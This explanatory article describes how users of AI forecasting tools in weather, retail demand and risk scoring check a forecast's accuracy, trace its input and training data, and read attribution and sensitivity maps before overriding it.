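# How users verify and override the outputs of AI forecasting tools

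## What AI forecasting tools do and where their users come in

An AI forecasting tool is a computer program that learns patterns from past cases and applies them to present conditions to estimate something nobody knows yet, such as where a hurricane will be on Friday, how many cartons of milk a shop will sell tomorrow, or how likely a patient is to be back in hospital within a month. The estimate can be a single number, a range or a probability. The user is the person who receives the forecast and acts on it or passes it on, such as a meteorologist who writes a warning, a planner who orders stock, or a doctor who decides whether to send a patient home. The developer, who built the model, is usually somebody else and often works for another organisation.

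The system forecast is the number a tool produces before anyone changes it. The final forecast is the number people act on or publish. Any change a user makes in between is an override, whether that means cutting two units from an order or discarding the forecast entirely. Forecasting researchers have long disagreed about whether overrides help. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting*, call human judgment a double-edged sword because people can notice a disruption that the model has no data on, but they also cling to the first number they saw and find patterns in noise.

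### One forecast, from past sales to an order

Take oat milk in one supermarket, and one number: how many cartons the shop will sell tomorrow, a Thursday.

The developer trains the model long before Thursday, using past cases called training data. Here, these might be several years of daily sales from many shops, along with each day's prices, promotions and holidays. During training, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model's estimates for those past days come close to actual sales. The parameters then stay fixed until the developer trains the model again.

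Tonight the retailer's software gives the trained model its input data, the current information it needs for one forecast: recent oat milk sales in this shop, tomorrow's price, the day of the week, and whether a promotion is running. Errors in input data and training data need different fixes. If last Tuesday's sales are missing because the till was offline, someone can fill the gap and run the forecast again. If the training data records days with empty shelves as days when nobody wanted oat milk, the error ends up in the model's parameters, every forecast may be too low, and only the developer can fix it.

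With some newer models, a shop's entire sales history is input data rather than training data. *Chronos-2* (2026) describes a general-purpose forecasting model that was trained on data from elsewhere and needs no training on the retailer's own records. The model forecasts directly from up to 8,192 past time steps of a series. The data supplied for each forecast therefore matters a great deal. *Chronos-2* (2025), an earlier paper on the same model, compares two sets of weekly sales forecasts for Rossmann, a European drugstore chain. One used past sales alone, and the other added promotions, holidays and other store data. The second set was substantially more accurate.

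The model's raw output is often a range. Chronos-2 gives quantiles for probabilities from 1% to 99%, and each quantile is the value that sales should stay below with that probability. For oat milk, the middle value might be 55 cartons, with a 10% chance of fewer than 42 and a 10% chance of more than 68.

A further stage, called post-processing, may change the forecast before the planner sees it. In a shop, this can be as simple as rounding to full cases, but it can also involve a second model. AIFS, the AI weather model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, uses a grid too coarse for the core of a hurricane and forecasts winds that are far too low. *AIFS-TC* (Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2026) describes a correction trained on the model's past errors and added to each new forecast. For storms in 2025, it reduced the average error in maximum wind speed from 28.9 knots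 to 10.8. An AI coding agent built the correction in a few hours under one scientist's direction, so such layers now take little time to add, and users can expect to meet more of them.

The last step is the decision. Our planner sees the forecast of 55 but knows that the rival supermarket across the road will be closed for repairs tomorrow. This is private information, meaning something relevant that the user knows and the model did not receive. The planner raises the forecast to 70 and orders accordingly.

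### Four families of tool

AI weather models learn mostly from reanalysis datasets, which are decades-long records of the global atmosphere. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett explains that they start from current conditions, as older models do, but then apply relationships learned from history instead of solving physical equations. This is fast, which makes it practical to run large ensembles, sets of forecasts for the same event whose spread indicates uncertainty. Google DeepMind's model can generate 1,000 scenarios for one storm, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports that the US weather agency NOAA made its own AI model by fine-tuning (further training) one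 from Google DeepMind.

The users here are professionals, such as the specialists at the US National Hurricane Center (NHC). They see the tracks and wind speeds from many models side by side, along with satellite and aircraft data. They cannot change a model's output, but they write the official forecast every six hours and may depart from any model.

Demand forecasting systems estimate sales for each product and place. *Accuracy-Preserving Stability Regularization for Large-Scale Retail Demand Forecasting* (2026) lists replenishment, inventory, production, labour and transport among the decisions that retailers and manufacturers base on these estimates. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the software produces a baseline forecast and demand planners review and adjust it. Nobody can study thousands of products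 a day, so which products a planner reviews depends heavily on which ones the software highlights. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a proposed design for forecasting pharmaceutical sales, has a queue of exceptions that shows why each item is there. For each item, the planner can inspect recent history, the state of the data, known events and past accuracy.

Other tools predict risks to individuals. A hospital's tool may estimate the chance that a patient will deteriorate, and a welfare agency's may score a report of possible child neglect. The clinician or caseworker typically sees a probability, a score or a coloured band, sometimes with a few contributing factors. They usually can't change the score, but they can decide against it, and they have often met the person and may know things that aren't in the model's data. These predictions are also hard to check afterwards, because a correct forecast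 looks like a false alarm if a nurse responds to the warning and the patient recovers.

The newest forecasting tools are language models, the technology behind chatbots, set up to give probabilities for events. The blogger Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. In five minutes and for $8, it gave him a probability of 7%, a page of reasons and 212 sources. A user of such a tool can open the sources, reword the question, or ignore the answer. The sources are part of the input data, but the user doesn't see the training data, the text from which the model originally learned. The percentage on the screen may also have been post-processed, so it need not be one that any single run of the model produced. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus,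 found that 86% of winning entrants in autumn 2025 combined several forecasts into one, and that some also capped extreme probabilities.

In at least two of these families, the tool is now as accurate as the expert or more so. For Atlantic storms in 2025, DeepMind's model had an average position error of 41.4 nautical miles two days ahead, compared with 49.2 for the NHC's official forecast, according to the NHC's own figures in *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). Hogsett's claim that the official forecast surpasses any individual model therefore held for that season's Atlantic tracks only at five days. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that by early September 2026 the model's lead over the official track forecast at five days had reached as much as 30%. Language models and experts are closer to equal. In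 *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters outscored the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a gap well within chance. Overrides can still be useful, but a user can no longer assume that an expert's changes will improve the forecast.

### Three separate questions

A user looking at an output can ask where it came from, whether it is likely to be right, and whether they are allowed to change it. People often confuse these questions, but the answer to one is a poor guide to the others.

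Forecasters can have decent grounds for trusting an AI model even when they know little about how it gets from its training data to a forecast. For Hurricane Isaias in October 2026, conventional models at first predicted a track towards southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model predicted one towards the western Florida Panhandle, where Isaias came ashore near Destin. The National Hurricane Center (NHC) had kept its forecasts close to DeepMind's from the first advisory. Its director, Michael Brennan, gave three reasons in KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*: the model had done well the season before, its forecasts changed less from one run to the next than those of physics-based models, and the NHC had helped Google train it on the agency's own best records of past storms. Yet nobody could say why the model predicted that track. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane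 researcher at the University of Miami, admits in KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) that this makes forecasters a little uncomfortable.

A forecast can also be wrong when the user finds no errors in its inputs. A planner might trace every input behind the oat milk forecast, find nothing wrong, and still run out because the forecast was too low.

Whether users may override a forecast depends more on their organisation and software than on accuracy. The hurricane specialists have full permission to do so. *Phorecaster365* lets planners accept, adjust, defer or escalate a forecast, and its design keeps the original number whenever a planner replaces it. A caseworker who is quite sure that a score is wrong may have no field for entering a different one.

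### Error, bias, calibration and skill

Users can judge whether a forecast is likely to be right by starting with the tool's record, which they can assess mostly with four measures. The example here uses four days of oat milk sales at a shop. The baseline forecast repeats the shop's sales from the same day last week, which is the crudest method available.

| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday |
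|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartons sold | 40 | 50 | 45 | 65 |
| System forecast | 44 | 48 | 41 | 55 |
| Baseline forecast | 50 | 44 | 53 | 57 |

Absolute error is the size of a miss, whatever its direction. The system's misses are 4, 2, 4 and 10 cartons, an average of 5. Bias is the average of the misses with their signs kept, so that forecasts above and below the truth cancel out: +4, −2, −4 and −10 give −3. The system runs low. (The planner's 70 for Thursday missed by 5 where the system missed by 10; forecast value added, the reduction in error from system forecast to final forecast, puts a number on that.)

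Error and bias are more useful together than alone. The uncorrected AIFS had an average error of 28.9 knots and a bias of −28.8, so practically every miss was too low. Such a consistent error is easy to remove, and the correction by Allen and colleagues reduced the bias to −1.9. The remaining 10.8 knots of error came mostly from a mix of high and low misses, which no constant adjustment would remove.

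Skill compares a forecast with a baseline:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The oat milk baseline misses by 10, 6, 8 and 8 cartons, an average of 8. The system's average miss is 5, so its skill is 100 × (8 − 5) / 8, or 37.5%. A skill of zero would mean the system did no better than the baseline, and a negative skill would mean it did worse. The NHC uses the same formula. Its official Atlantic track forecasts in 2025 missed by 53.4 nautical miles at two days, while a simple model that uses only the storm's own motion and the behavior of past storms missed by 190.6, so the official forecasts had a skill of 72.0%.

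Skill corrects for how hard the cases were by comparing a forecast's error with a baseline's. The NHC's two-day forecasts of Atlantic wind speed were off by 13.7 knots in 2025, compared with 10.0 over the previous five years. But the storms had become harder to predict. The baseline's error also rose, from 16.5 to 23.1 knots, and skill increased slightly, from 39.4% to 40.7%. Skill also depends on which baseline is used. With DeepMind's model as the baseline for the 2025 Atlantic tracks, the official forecast's skill at two days is about −19%.

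A tool's probabilities are well calibrated if they match how often events happen. When it gives a 70% chance, for example, the event should happen about 70% of the time. NHC specialists assign each patch of disturbed weather a chance of becoming a tropical cyclone within two days and within seven. Cangialosi and colleagues compared 664 of these Atlantic outlooks from 2025 with what followed. The two-day chances were generally well calibrated, but in the seven-day outlooks, storms formed more often than forecast when the stated chance was 10% to 30%. Even a well-calibrated tool can be useless for a decision about one case. If a tool gave every patient the hospital's average readmission rate, it would be well calibrated but wouldn't help a doctor decide who should stay.

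### Why a good average does not settle one forecast

A forecasting system can beat a crude baseline over a week and still do worse on the day that matters. The oat milk system had a skill of 37.5% over the week, but on Thursday, the day of the order, it missed by 10 cartons, while the baseline, last week's number, missed by 8.

Real forecast records show the same pattern. In the NHC's track forecasts for 2021 to 2025, the mean error is higher than the median at every lead time because a few very large misses raise it, so the typical forecast is better than the mean suggests. Accuracy also varies with the quantity being forecast. DeepMind's model had the best track forecast for Isaias but did less well than the NHC's blended forecast on the storm's strength. Consistency varies from storm to storm. Brennan praised the AI models' consistency during Isaias, while Lowry describes DeepMind's forecasts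 for Hurricane Lowell, a month earlier, as erratic at first, even though their error was the lowest of all.

Users can look up a tool's record in cases like the present one. Allen and colleagues examined this record for rapid intensification, when a storm's winds rise by at least 30 knots in a day. In the Atlantic and eastern Pacific, their corrected model's error was 11.0 knots over all cases and 20.9 knots in cases of rapid intensification, where its forecasts were nearly always too low. The official human forecasts did about the same. Some of that low bias arises because the storms were selected for having strengthened sharply, and most forecasts made before such strengthening will look too low. Because the selection depends on the outcome, a forecaster facing a new storm cannot yet know which error figure applies. Narrow categories also contain few cases. The comparison's figures for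 Category 5, the strongest hurricanes, come from just two storms.

For one-off events, there may be no record of similar cases. When Alexander asked a second AI system whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040, it gave 8.8%, and a human forecaster gave 5 to 10%. Their agreement with the first system's 7% is mildly reassuring, but less so if all three relied on the same published articles. Whether or not the rate has halved by 2040, the outcome won't show if 7% was the right probability.

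## Finding out which input data produced a forecast

Suppose a shop has lately sold between 40 and 65 cartons of oat milk a day, and the forecast for tomorrow is 31. The planner has reason to doubt the forecast before tomorrow's sales come in. The input data might explain why it is so low, but the system's average error can't. Checking the data takes four steps.

The planner first finds the run that produced the 31 on the screen, since forecasting software may make several forecasts for the same day, such as one at 8 p.m. and another at midnight once new prices are in. The planner then looks up the exact values that run read, along with the day each value describes and the time it reached the system, and checks for values that are missing, late or substituted. In this case, Tuesday's sales are zero because the till was offline and the software replaced the missing figure with a zero.

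Asking which inputs moved the forecast makes sense only after that. An explanation tool applied to this run would attribute the low forecast to weak recent sales. That would correctly describe the model's arithmetic but mislead the planner, because sales weren't weak.

### What a lineage record contains

Users can trace a forecast to its input data only if somebody recorded where the forecast came from. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, published a general scheme for such records in *PROV-DM* (2013). The scheme describes the history of a piece of data using three types of item. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a forecast. An activity takes place over a period of time and uses or generates entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility for what happened.

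A record for the oat milk forecast might look like this:

| Item | Type | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Sales table as it stood at 11:40 p.m. on Wednesday | Entity | The midnight run used it |
| Price and promotion file for Thursday | Entity | The midnight run used it |
| Trained model, version 14 | Entity | The midnight run used it |
| Midnight run | Activity | The retailer's forecasting team was responsible |
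| System forecast, 31 cartons | Entity | The midnight run generated it |

The planner reads the table from the bottom up, from the doubtful number to the run that produced it, then to that run's inputs. W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) describes a similar search. A blogger called Betty suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime figures. Using the record, she traces the article to the chart, then to a set of figures grouped by region, and finally to the government dataset and the list of regions behind them. She also finds the name of the man who grouped the figures and drew the chart, and the company he worked for, so she knows whom to ask.

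A lineage record can show that a run used a file without showing that the file affected the forecast. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes a colour but never puts it on the canvas. Similarly, the midnight run may have read a promotion file that did not change the forecast.

### Keeping the data as they stood

On Thursday morning the till reconnects and uploads Tuesday's real sales, so the sales table now shows 47 cartons. Anyone who investigates the forecast of 31 on Friday will find no error in the table to explain it, and if they run the model again they'll get a forecast in the fifties.

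The retailer can prevent this by keeping each vintage of the data, meaning the values as they stood at a particular moment. W3C's scheme treats every revision of a dataset as a new entity, with a link to the version it replaced and the times at which people or programs generated and used it. A company can save a copy of the inputs with every run. It can also forbid overwriting figures, so that each correction becomes a new row with its own arrival time. Software can then rebuild the table as it stood at 11:40 p.m. on Wednesday.

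Managers also need the input data as it stood at the time to judge a planner's override. A planner who raised the forecast from 31 to 50 on Wednesday night was reacting to a zero that no longer appears in the table. The change would make no sense to a manager who had only the corrected data.

### Where a weather model's starting state comes from

Tracing a forecast to its input data is harder for weather forecasters, because the main input to most of their models is itself partly a forecast. A global model needs starting values for temperature, wind and humidity everywhere, including places where nobody measures them. Weather centres therefore take an earlier short forecast from a physics-based model and correct it with new readings from satellites, balloons, ships and ground stations. This process, called data assimilation, produces a complete grid of estimated values called an analysis.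 Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026), in *WeatherNext 3*, note that most leading global AI models both train on analyses and start from them. The models also inherit the known biases of analyses, particularly in rainfall and surface temperature.

A forecaster can trace such a model's output to a particular analysis, and even to particular points on its grid, but usually no further. The value at a point over the Pacific may depend heavily on a passing ship's report or almost entirely on the earlier forecast, and the forecaster can't tell which from the grid alone. Only the weather centre that ran the assimilation can trace the value further back.

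Timestamps can also mislead users about which data went into a forecast. WeatherNext 3, a Google DeepMind model, makes a new forecast every hour from recent satellite images and an analysis. At 14:00 UTC, it uses the hourly images from 08:00 to 13:00, the newest available. It also takes the state of the atmosphere at 08:00 as input, but the latest available analysis describes 06:00. Rasp and colleagues designed the system to fill this gap with a two-hour forecast made from the 06:00 analysis. Someone who finds "08:00 state" in a log could therefore mistake that forecast for a blend of 08:00 observations.

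A forecast can also change when the system that produces its input data is updated. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies WeatherNext 3's analyses, released a new version of its physics-based system on 12 May 2026. Google's developers trained the operational model on data up to the end of June and added experimental output from the new version going back to January, to give the model as much data from that version as possible. A lineage record would not show such a change if it gave the version of the AI model but not the version of the system that produced the analysis.

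### Models that read observations directly

Some newer systems drop the physics-based analysis. ECMWF's GraphDOP takes satellite and station readings as input and uses no analysis, even in training. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) describes a system that keeps a gridded starting state but produces it with a separate AI model trained only against station measurements.

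Researchers can trace a GraphDOP forecast back to individual readings. In *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP*, Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues (2025) did this for a 12-hour temperature forecast for Kerguelen, an island in the southern Indian Ocean. The most influential satellite readings lay to the west, where the wind was coming from. The researchers also examined forecasts of the storm, formerly Hurricane Martin, that reached Ireland on 8 November 2022. The most influential humidity readings lay just west of Ireland in the forecast made a day earlier, and further out over the Atlantic in those made two and three days earlier. Both patterns are what a meteorologist would hope to see.

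Laloyaux and colleagues also estimated whether each reading had made the forecast better or worse. Over the first two months of 2023, most types of data reduced the error in 12-hour forecasts, but two channels of one microwave instrument increased it. Which data helped also depended on how far ahead the forecast was. For temperatures around the Antarctic coast, weather balloons had slightly more effect than any satellite channel at one day, but satellites had far more effect at four days.

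This second method compares the forecast with what later happened, so a forecaster on shift can't use it, though it can help a later investigation. Faults in the model can also distort its results. GraphDOP's forecasts are slightly too cold over northern Canada, so a thermometer there that reads colder than the forecast will tend to count as harmful, even if the reading is right.

### How much of the uncertainty comes from the observations

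A model may keep producing forecasts with no visible sign that an input is missing. Aardvark Weather, another system that reads observations directly, represents a lost data stream with zeros, just as it represents an area without stations. In August 2026, Almeida, Otero and colleagues used this property in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* to find out how much of a forecast's uncertainty comes from the observations and how much from the model.

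The original Aardvark gives a single forecast. Almeida and colleagues added random variation in two places: the component that turns observations into a starting state, and the component that moves that state forward in time. They drew seven starting states and ran the model seven times from each, which gave 49 forecasts. The total variance, a measure of spread, then splits exactly in two:

total variance = variance between the group averages + average variance within the groups

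A small example shows how this works. Take two starting states with two runs each, and treat these four as the only possible outcomes. One starting state leads to 10 and 12 degrees and the other to 14 and 16. The group averages are 11 and 15, and their variance is 4. Within each group the variance is 1. The total is 5, so four fifths of the uncertainty comes from the starting state. (With real samples, Almeida and colleagues also subtract the noise that a small number of runs adds to each group's average.)

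For Aardvark, by contrast, the observations accounted for 13% of the variance one day ahead and 4% ten days ahead, and the model accounted for the rest. To test this split, Almeida and colleagues withheld the readings of IASI, an infrared instrument on European weather satellites and the most influential data stream. The variance due to observations rose by between 66% and 84% over the first four days, while the variance due to the model changed by at most about 10%. When they withheld the balloon data, which had the least influence, both parts changed by no more than about 1%.

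Losing the data from IASI, the system's most useful instrument, changed the ensemble's total spread by only −3% to +4%. A forecaster who watched only the spread would not have noticed the loss, but a list of the data that arrived would have shown it immediately.

The percentages are less reliable than the test. Almeida and colleagues treat the share due to observations as a minimum, partly because their starting states varied too little relative to the errors in those states. Training the forecasting component differently raised the share at one day from 14% to 25%. They also checked only one year of weather.

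*Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, November 2026) gives a more basic reason for caution. Vonich and Hakim had earlier adjusted the starting states of GraphCast, Google DeepMind's AI weather model, so that its forecasts would match the later weather as closely as possible. This cut the ten-day error by 86% on average. If the new starting states had been closer to the real atmosphere, they should have helped other models nearly as much, but they cut the error of Huawei's Pangu-Weather by at most 21%. Much of the adjustment had evidently compensated for GraphCast's own faults.

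In the new experiments, Vonich and Hakim adjusted GraphCast's parameters instead of the starting state, and the forecasts improved by a similar amount. Combinations of the two did about as well. The improvement is therefore not enough to tell whether the starting state or the model caused the error. Testing changes on a second model narrows the possibilities. When Vonich and Hakim accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts, the gap between the two models' gains shrank from 64% to 10%. An investigator with only one model can't make this check, and has reason to be wary of any report that attributes an exact percentage of a forecast's error to "the data".

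### Dividing a forecast among its inputs

A planner whose input data is clean may still want to know why a forecast is so high. Feature attribution methods assign each input variable a share of the forecast. The best-known method uses Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, where they are used to divide a joint payoff fairly among players.

Suppose a model forecasts sales of 100 units on an ordinary day, 130 with a promotion alone, 110 with a price cut alone, and 160 with both. Together the promotion and price cut add 60 units, which is 20 more than the sum of their separate effects, and it isn't obvious how to divide that extra 20 between them. The Shapley method adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the forecast.

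| Order | Promotion adds | Price cut adds |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion first, then price cut | 30 | 30 |
| Price cut first, then promotion | 50 | 10 |
| Average | 40 | 20 |

The promotion gets 40 units of credit and the price cut 20. For any number of inputs *n*, the formula is:

credit of input *i* = sum over every group *S* of the other inputs of [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *f*(*S* and *i*) − *f*(*S*) ]

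Here *f*(*S*) is the forecast made with the actual values of the inputs in *S* and baseline values for the rest, and |*S*| is the number of inputs in *S*. The fraction is the share of all orders of the inputs in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*. The credits add up to the difference between the forecast and the baseline forecast, so they are easy to show as bars on a screen. But the number of possible groups of inputs doubles with each added input and passes a million at 20, so most software approximates the credits.

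An input's credit is its fair share of a total and doesn't predict what would happen without that input. The promotion's credit was 40, but if the planner cancels the promotion and keeps the price cut, the model's forecast falls by 50, from 160 to 110.

The result also depends on the baseline. Suppose the software compares tomorrow with the same day last week, when the promotion was already running and the starting point was 130. The price cut now gets credit for all 30 extra units, and the promotion gets none. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a real example, a network that estimated global temperature from a map. Its estimate for 2022 drew on broad areas of the tropics and subtropics when the baseline was zero degrees, but land and the middle latitudes stood out when the baseline was the late nineteenth century. Both results were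 correct for their baselines, so a screen that shows credits without naming the baseline gives an incomplete explanation.

Inputs that move together cause a worse problem. Suppose this retailer has always run promotions and price cuts on the same days. The training data then contain only days with both and days with neither, so the model's forecasts for one without the other are guesses. A second model might forecast 110 for the promotion alone and 130 for the price cut alone. The two models would agree on every kind of day that has occurred, yet the second would attribute 20 to the promotion and 40 to the price cut, and the sales records could not show which is right. Some researchers group related inputs or remove some of them. One team studying monsoon storms, cited by Higgs and colleagues, removed variables until every remaining pair had a correlation below 0.5. Researchers do not yet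 know how much the problem distorts attributions in full-sized weather models.

### Sensitivity maps

A weather model may have millions of input values, too many to compute exact Shapley values. Researchers usually compute a gradient instead, which measures how much one chosen output, such as the wind over a city on Friday, would change with a tiny change in each input. This takes little extra work for a neural network, because developers use the same calculation to train it. Plotted on a map, the gradient shows where the forecast is most sensitive to the starting state. *Sensitivity Analysis for Climate Science with Generative Flow Models* (2025) extends the method to models that build a forecast by gradually removing noise, and reduces the computing time from days or weeks on a supercomputer to minutes or hours on one graphics processor. It also includes a simple check for any such map,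 which is to change an input slightly, run the model again, and see whether the forecast changes as the gradient implies.

A forecast's sensitivity to an input can differ from how much of the forecast that input accounts for. Suppose a sales model's forecast rises with the size of a discount but levels off above 30%. At a discount of 40%, the gradient is zero because a slightly larger discount would change nothing, yet the discount may account for half of the forecast. Higgs and colleagues measured how far methods for estimating the two diverge by training a network to imitate the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic system of three equations from 1963 whose true sensitivities can be calculated. Across 500 states of the system, plain gradients had a correlation of about zero with a common method that multiplies each gradient by the input's value. So when two explanation tools disagree about a forecast,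 both may be describing the model correctly.

Once the outcome is known, users can run the same calculation on the forecast's error. *Forecast error diagnostics in neural weather models* (2025) points out that the gradient of the error is the same as the gradient of the forecast, apart from its sign. A bright patch over the Atlantic on the resulting map therefore marks a place where a mistake in the starting state would have affected the forecast, but doesn't show that there was a mistake there.

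The evidence is mixed on whether the sensitivities match the real atmosphere. Higgs and colleagues review two comparisons with physics-based models. For Xynthia, the storm that hit western Europe in 2010, an AI model and a physics-based one both traced the strengthening to the same narrow band of moisture. But in a 2026 comparison, GraphCast's sensitivity to moisture was about ten times too large and lacked the upstream pattern expected from physics.

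*Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compares the gradients of four types of neural network, which measure how sensitive a forecast is to each input, with the exact gradients from a simulation. All four networks were trained on the same simulated fluid, heated from below, and all forecast well, with average errors below about 12% after 100 steps. On a scale where 1 means that the pattern of sensitivities matches perfectly, the best network scored about 0.8, another 0.5, and the other two 0.3. One of the two lowest-scoring networks was the second most accurate forecaster.

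Chen and colleagues also changed the inputs and ran the networks again, and each network's output changed much as its own gradients implied. The maps therefore reflected the networks accurately, even though the networks had modelled the fluid incorrectly. The main limit on every method of this kind is that an attribution shows how the model arrived at its number, which may be quite different from what caused the weather or the sales. It also can't show the effect of something that was never in the model's input, such as the closure of the supermarket across the road.

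A strange map can still give a forecaster good reason to check a forecast more closely, for example if a forecast of heavy rain depends mainly on a region from which no air could arrive in time. A sensible map is weaker evidence. In the Lorenz test, the network's sensitivities fitted the equations worst in the calm regions where its forecasts were most accurate, because errors grow slowly there and a model can forecast well even if it gets the physics wrong.

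### An explanation screen for Korean forecasters

Most of these methods come from researchers who study models, and few teams have asked working forecasters what they want. *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that did so in South Korea. The team's model uses seven radar images, taken ten minutes apart, to predict no rain, light rain or heavy rain for each of the next six hours. Between April 2022 and April 2023, the team held 16 online meetings with the national meteorological research institute and three sessions with outside experts. Forecasters wanted to know how well the model does in different types of rain, why it expects a rain cell to grow or fade, and how far to trust it at each place on the map.

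Kim and colleagues built three modules for a model that forecasts rain from radar images. The first sorts the current situation into one of several rainfall types and shows the model's record for that type. The second is a heat map showing which parts of the radar image most influenced the forecast. To choose a method for making the map, they erased the parts each method ranked as most important, step by step, and measured how quickly the predictions got worse. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input, did best. The third module shows corrected probabilities, because the model had been very overconfident at longer ranges. For forecasts six hours ahead, the correction reduced the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy from 32 percentage points to 0.3.

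The developers learned from the heat maps that the area the model drew on reached, on average, about 150 kilometres from the point it was predicting. Rain moving at 60 kilometres an hour crosses that distance in two and a half hours, so forecasts for three hours ahead and beyond may be partly guesswork. The experts also found a flaw in one case of monsoon rain, where the map highlighted the edge of the radar's range, most likely because the rain was arriving from outside it.

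Four forecasters from the Korea Meteorological Administration then compared three versions of the screen. One showed only predictions, another added the three modules, and the last had simpler explanations and extra weather maps. The forecasters trusted the predictions more with explanations than without. This is weak evidence at best, since only four people took part, and more trust is useful only if the forecasts are reliable. The survey didn't test whether explanations help users catch errors.

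The users found the heat map hard to understand, even though it had passed its technical test. They thought they were unlikely to use either the heat map or the confidence display at work, where they often have to decide quickly. The only remaining option was the model's record by type of rain, which doesn't show which input data produced a forecast.

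## Finding out which training data shaped a forecast

A forecast can be wrong even when its input data are complete and correct, because the model may have learned something misleading from past cases. A user who suspects this can check what the training set contained, retrieve past cases that resemble the current one, or estimate how the forecast would change if the developer removed certain cases and retrained the model. The third method, called training data attribution, gives the strongest evidence but usually needs access that only the developer has.

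### What the training set contained

A list of the training data is most useful for showing what could not have shaped a forecast. A model trained on data up to 2017 learned nothing from a heatwave in 2021. If a retailer's training data include no discounts above 30%, even a precise-looking forecast for a half-price sale is an extrapolation.

Finding a case in the training set is only weak evidence that it shaped a forecast. Many global weather models were trained on ERA5, a reanalysis by ECMWF, the European weather centre. Sampled four times a day, ERA5 provides about 57,000 snapshots of the atmosphere from 1979 to 2017, and most of them probably had little effect on any particular forecast.

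It can also be hard to establish what data a model was trained on, because developers often train models in stages. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast on ERA5, a European reanalysis dataset, and NOAA then fine-tuned GraphCast on its own analyses to build its AI model. That model's parameters reflect both datasets, so a user who knew only about NOAA's data would overlook the decades of ERA5 data.

Data used early in training may still affect a model's forecasts after it has been trained on newer data. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues examined two Google DeepMind models, GenCast and FGN, in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026). Both were trained first on ERA5, in which cyclone winds are too weak, and then on ECMWF's more detailed operational analyses. In forecasts of cyclones from 2025, both models' winds and central pressures were closer to ERA5's than to those in the operational analyses.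 ERA5 may therefore still be shaping these forecasts, but Chalumeau and colleagues caution that resemblance to training data doesn't prove the data caused it.

For temperatures in the mountains, the later training data seem to matter more. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found that the same two models reproduced mountain detail from the operational analyses. This counted as error when the forecasts were compared with ERA5, which smooths that detail out. The difference may arise because the fine-tuning data contain the same mountains every day but intense cyclones only rarely, though neither team tested this.

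### Similar past cases

Forecasters have long searched archives for analogs, past days that resemble today, to see what happened next. Software can do the same for an AI forecast and show the user the ten closest matches. A forecaster will want to know if four of the ten were followed by floods. But the list doesn't show which training data shaped the forecast, because an AI weather model doesn't work by looking up its nearest match.

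One earlier estimate, based on analogs (past days with similar weather), was that forecasting the weather from data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records. Current AI models do well with about 40 years. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference partly to the fact that a neural network fits one smooth function to all its training cases together. As a result, days that look quite unlike today also help to set the parameters behind today's forecast.

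The training case most similar to a forecast can have much less influence on it than a case that looks very different. Suppose a model forecasts a shop's sales by averaging its training cases. On five past Saturdays, the shop sold 100, 110, 90, 100 and 200 bottles of water, with the 200 on the day of a marathon, so the model forecasts 120 for next Saturday. The Saturday with 110 sales is closest to the forecast, but removing it would raise the forecast by only 2.5. Removing the marathon day, whose sales are furthest from the forecast, would lower the forecast by 20, to 100.

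Near-duplicates cause a different problem. If a more flexible model has learned from ten almost identical marathon days, a search for cases like the next marathon would put all ten at the top of the list. But removing any one of them from the training data might not change the forecast, because the other nine carry the same information.

### Estimating the effect of removing a case

A developer could measure influence exactly by retraining the model without each case in turn, but this takes as many training runs as there are cases. An influence function, a tool from statistics, estimates the result without retraining. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, set out the standard formula. If the developer removes case *z* from a training set of *n* cases, then:

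change in loss on a test case ≈ (1/*n*) × (gradient of the test loss) × (inverse Hessian) × (gradient of the loss on *z*)

Loss is the measure of error that training tries to reduce, such as the squared difference between forecast and outcome. The rightmost term in the formula, the gradient of the loss on *z*, shows how strongly and in which direction *z* pulls on each of the model's parameters. At the end of training, the pulls of all the cases cancel out, so removing one lets the parameters move.

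The Hessian is a table of second derivatives that measures how sharply the average loss over the training set rises as the parameters move away from their final values. Its inverse converts the pull of *z* into a change in the parameters, which is larger for those that the training data constrain less. The gradient of the test loss then converts this into a change in the error on the test case. A positive result means that *z* was helping, because the error would grow without it.

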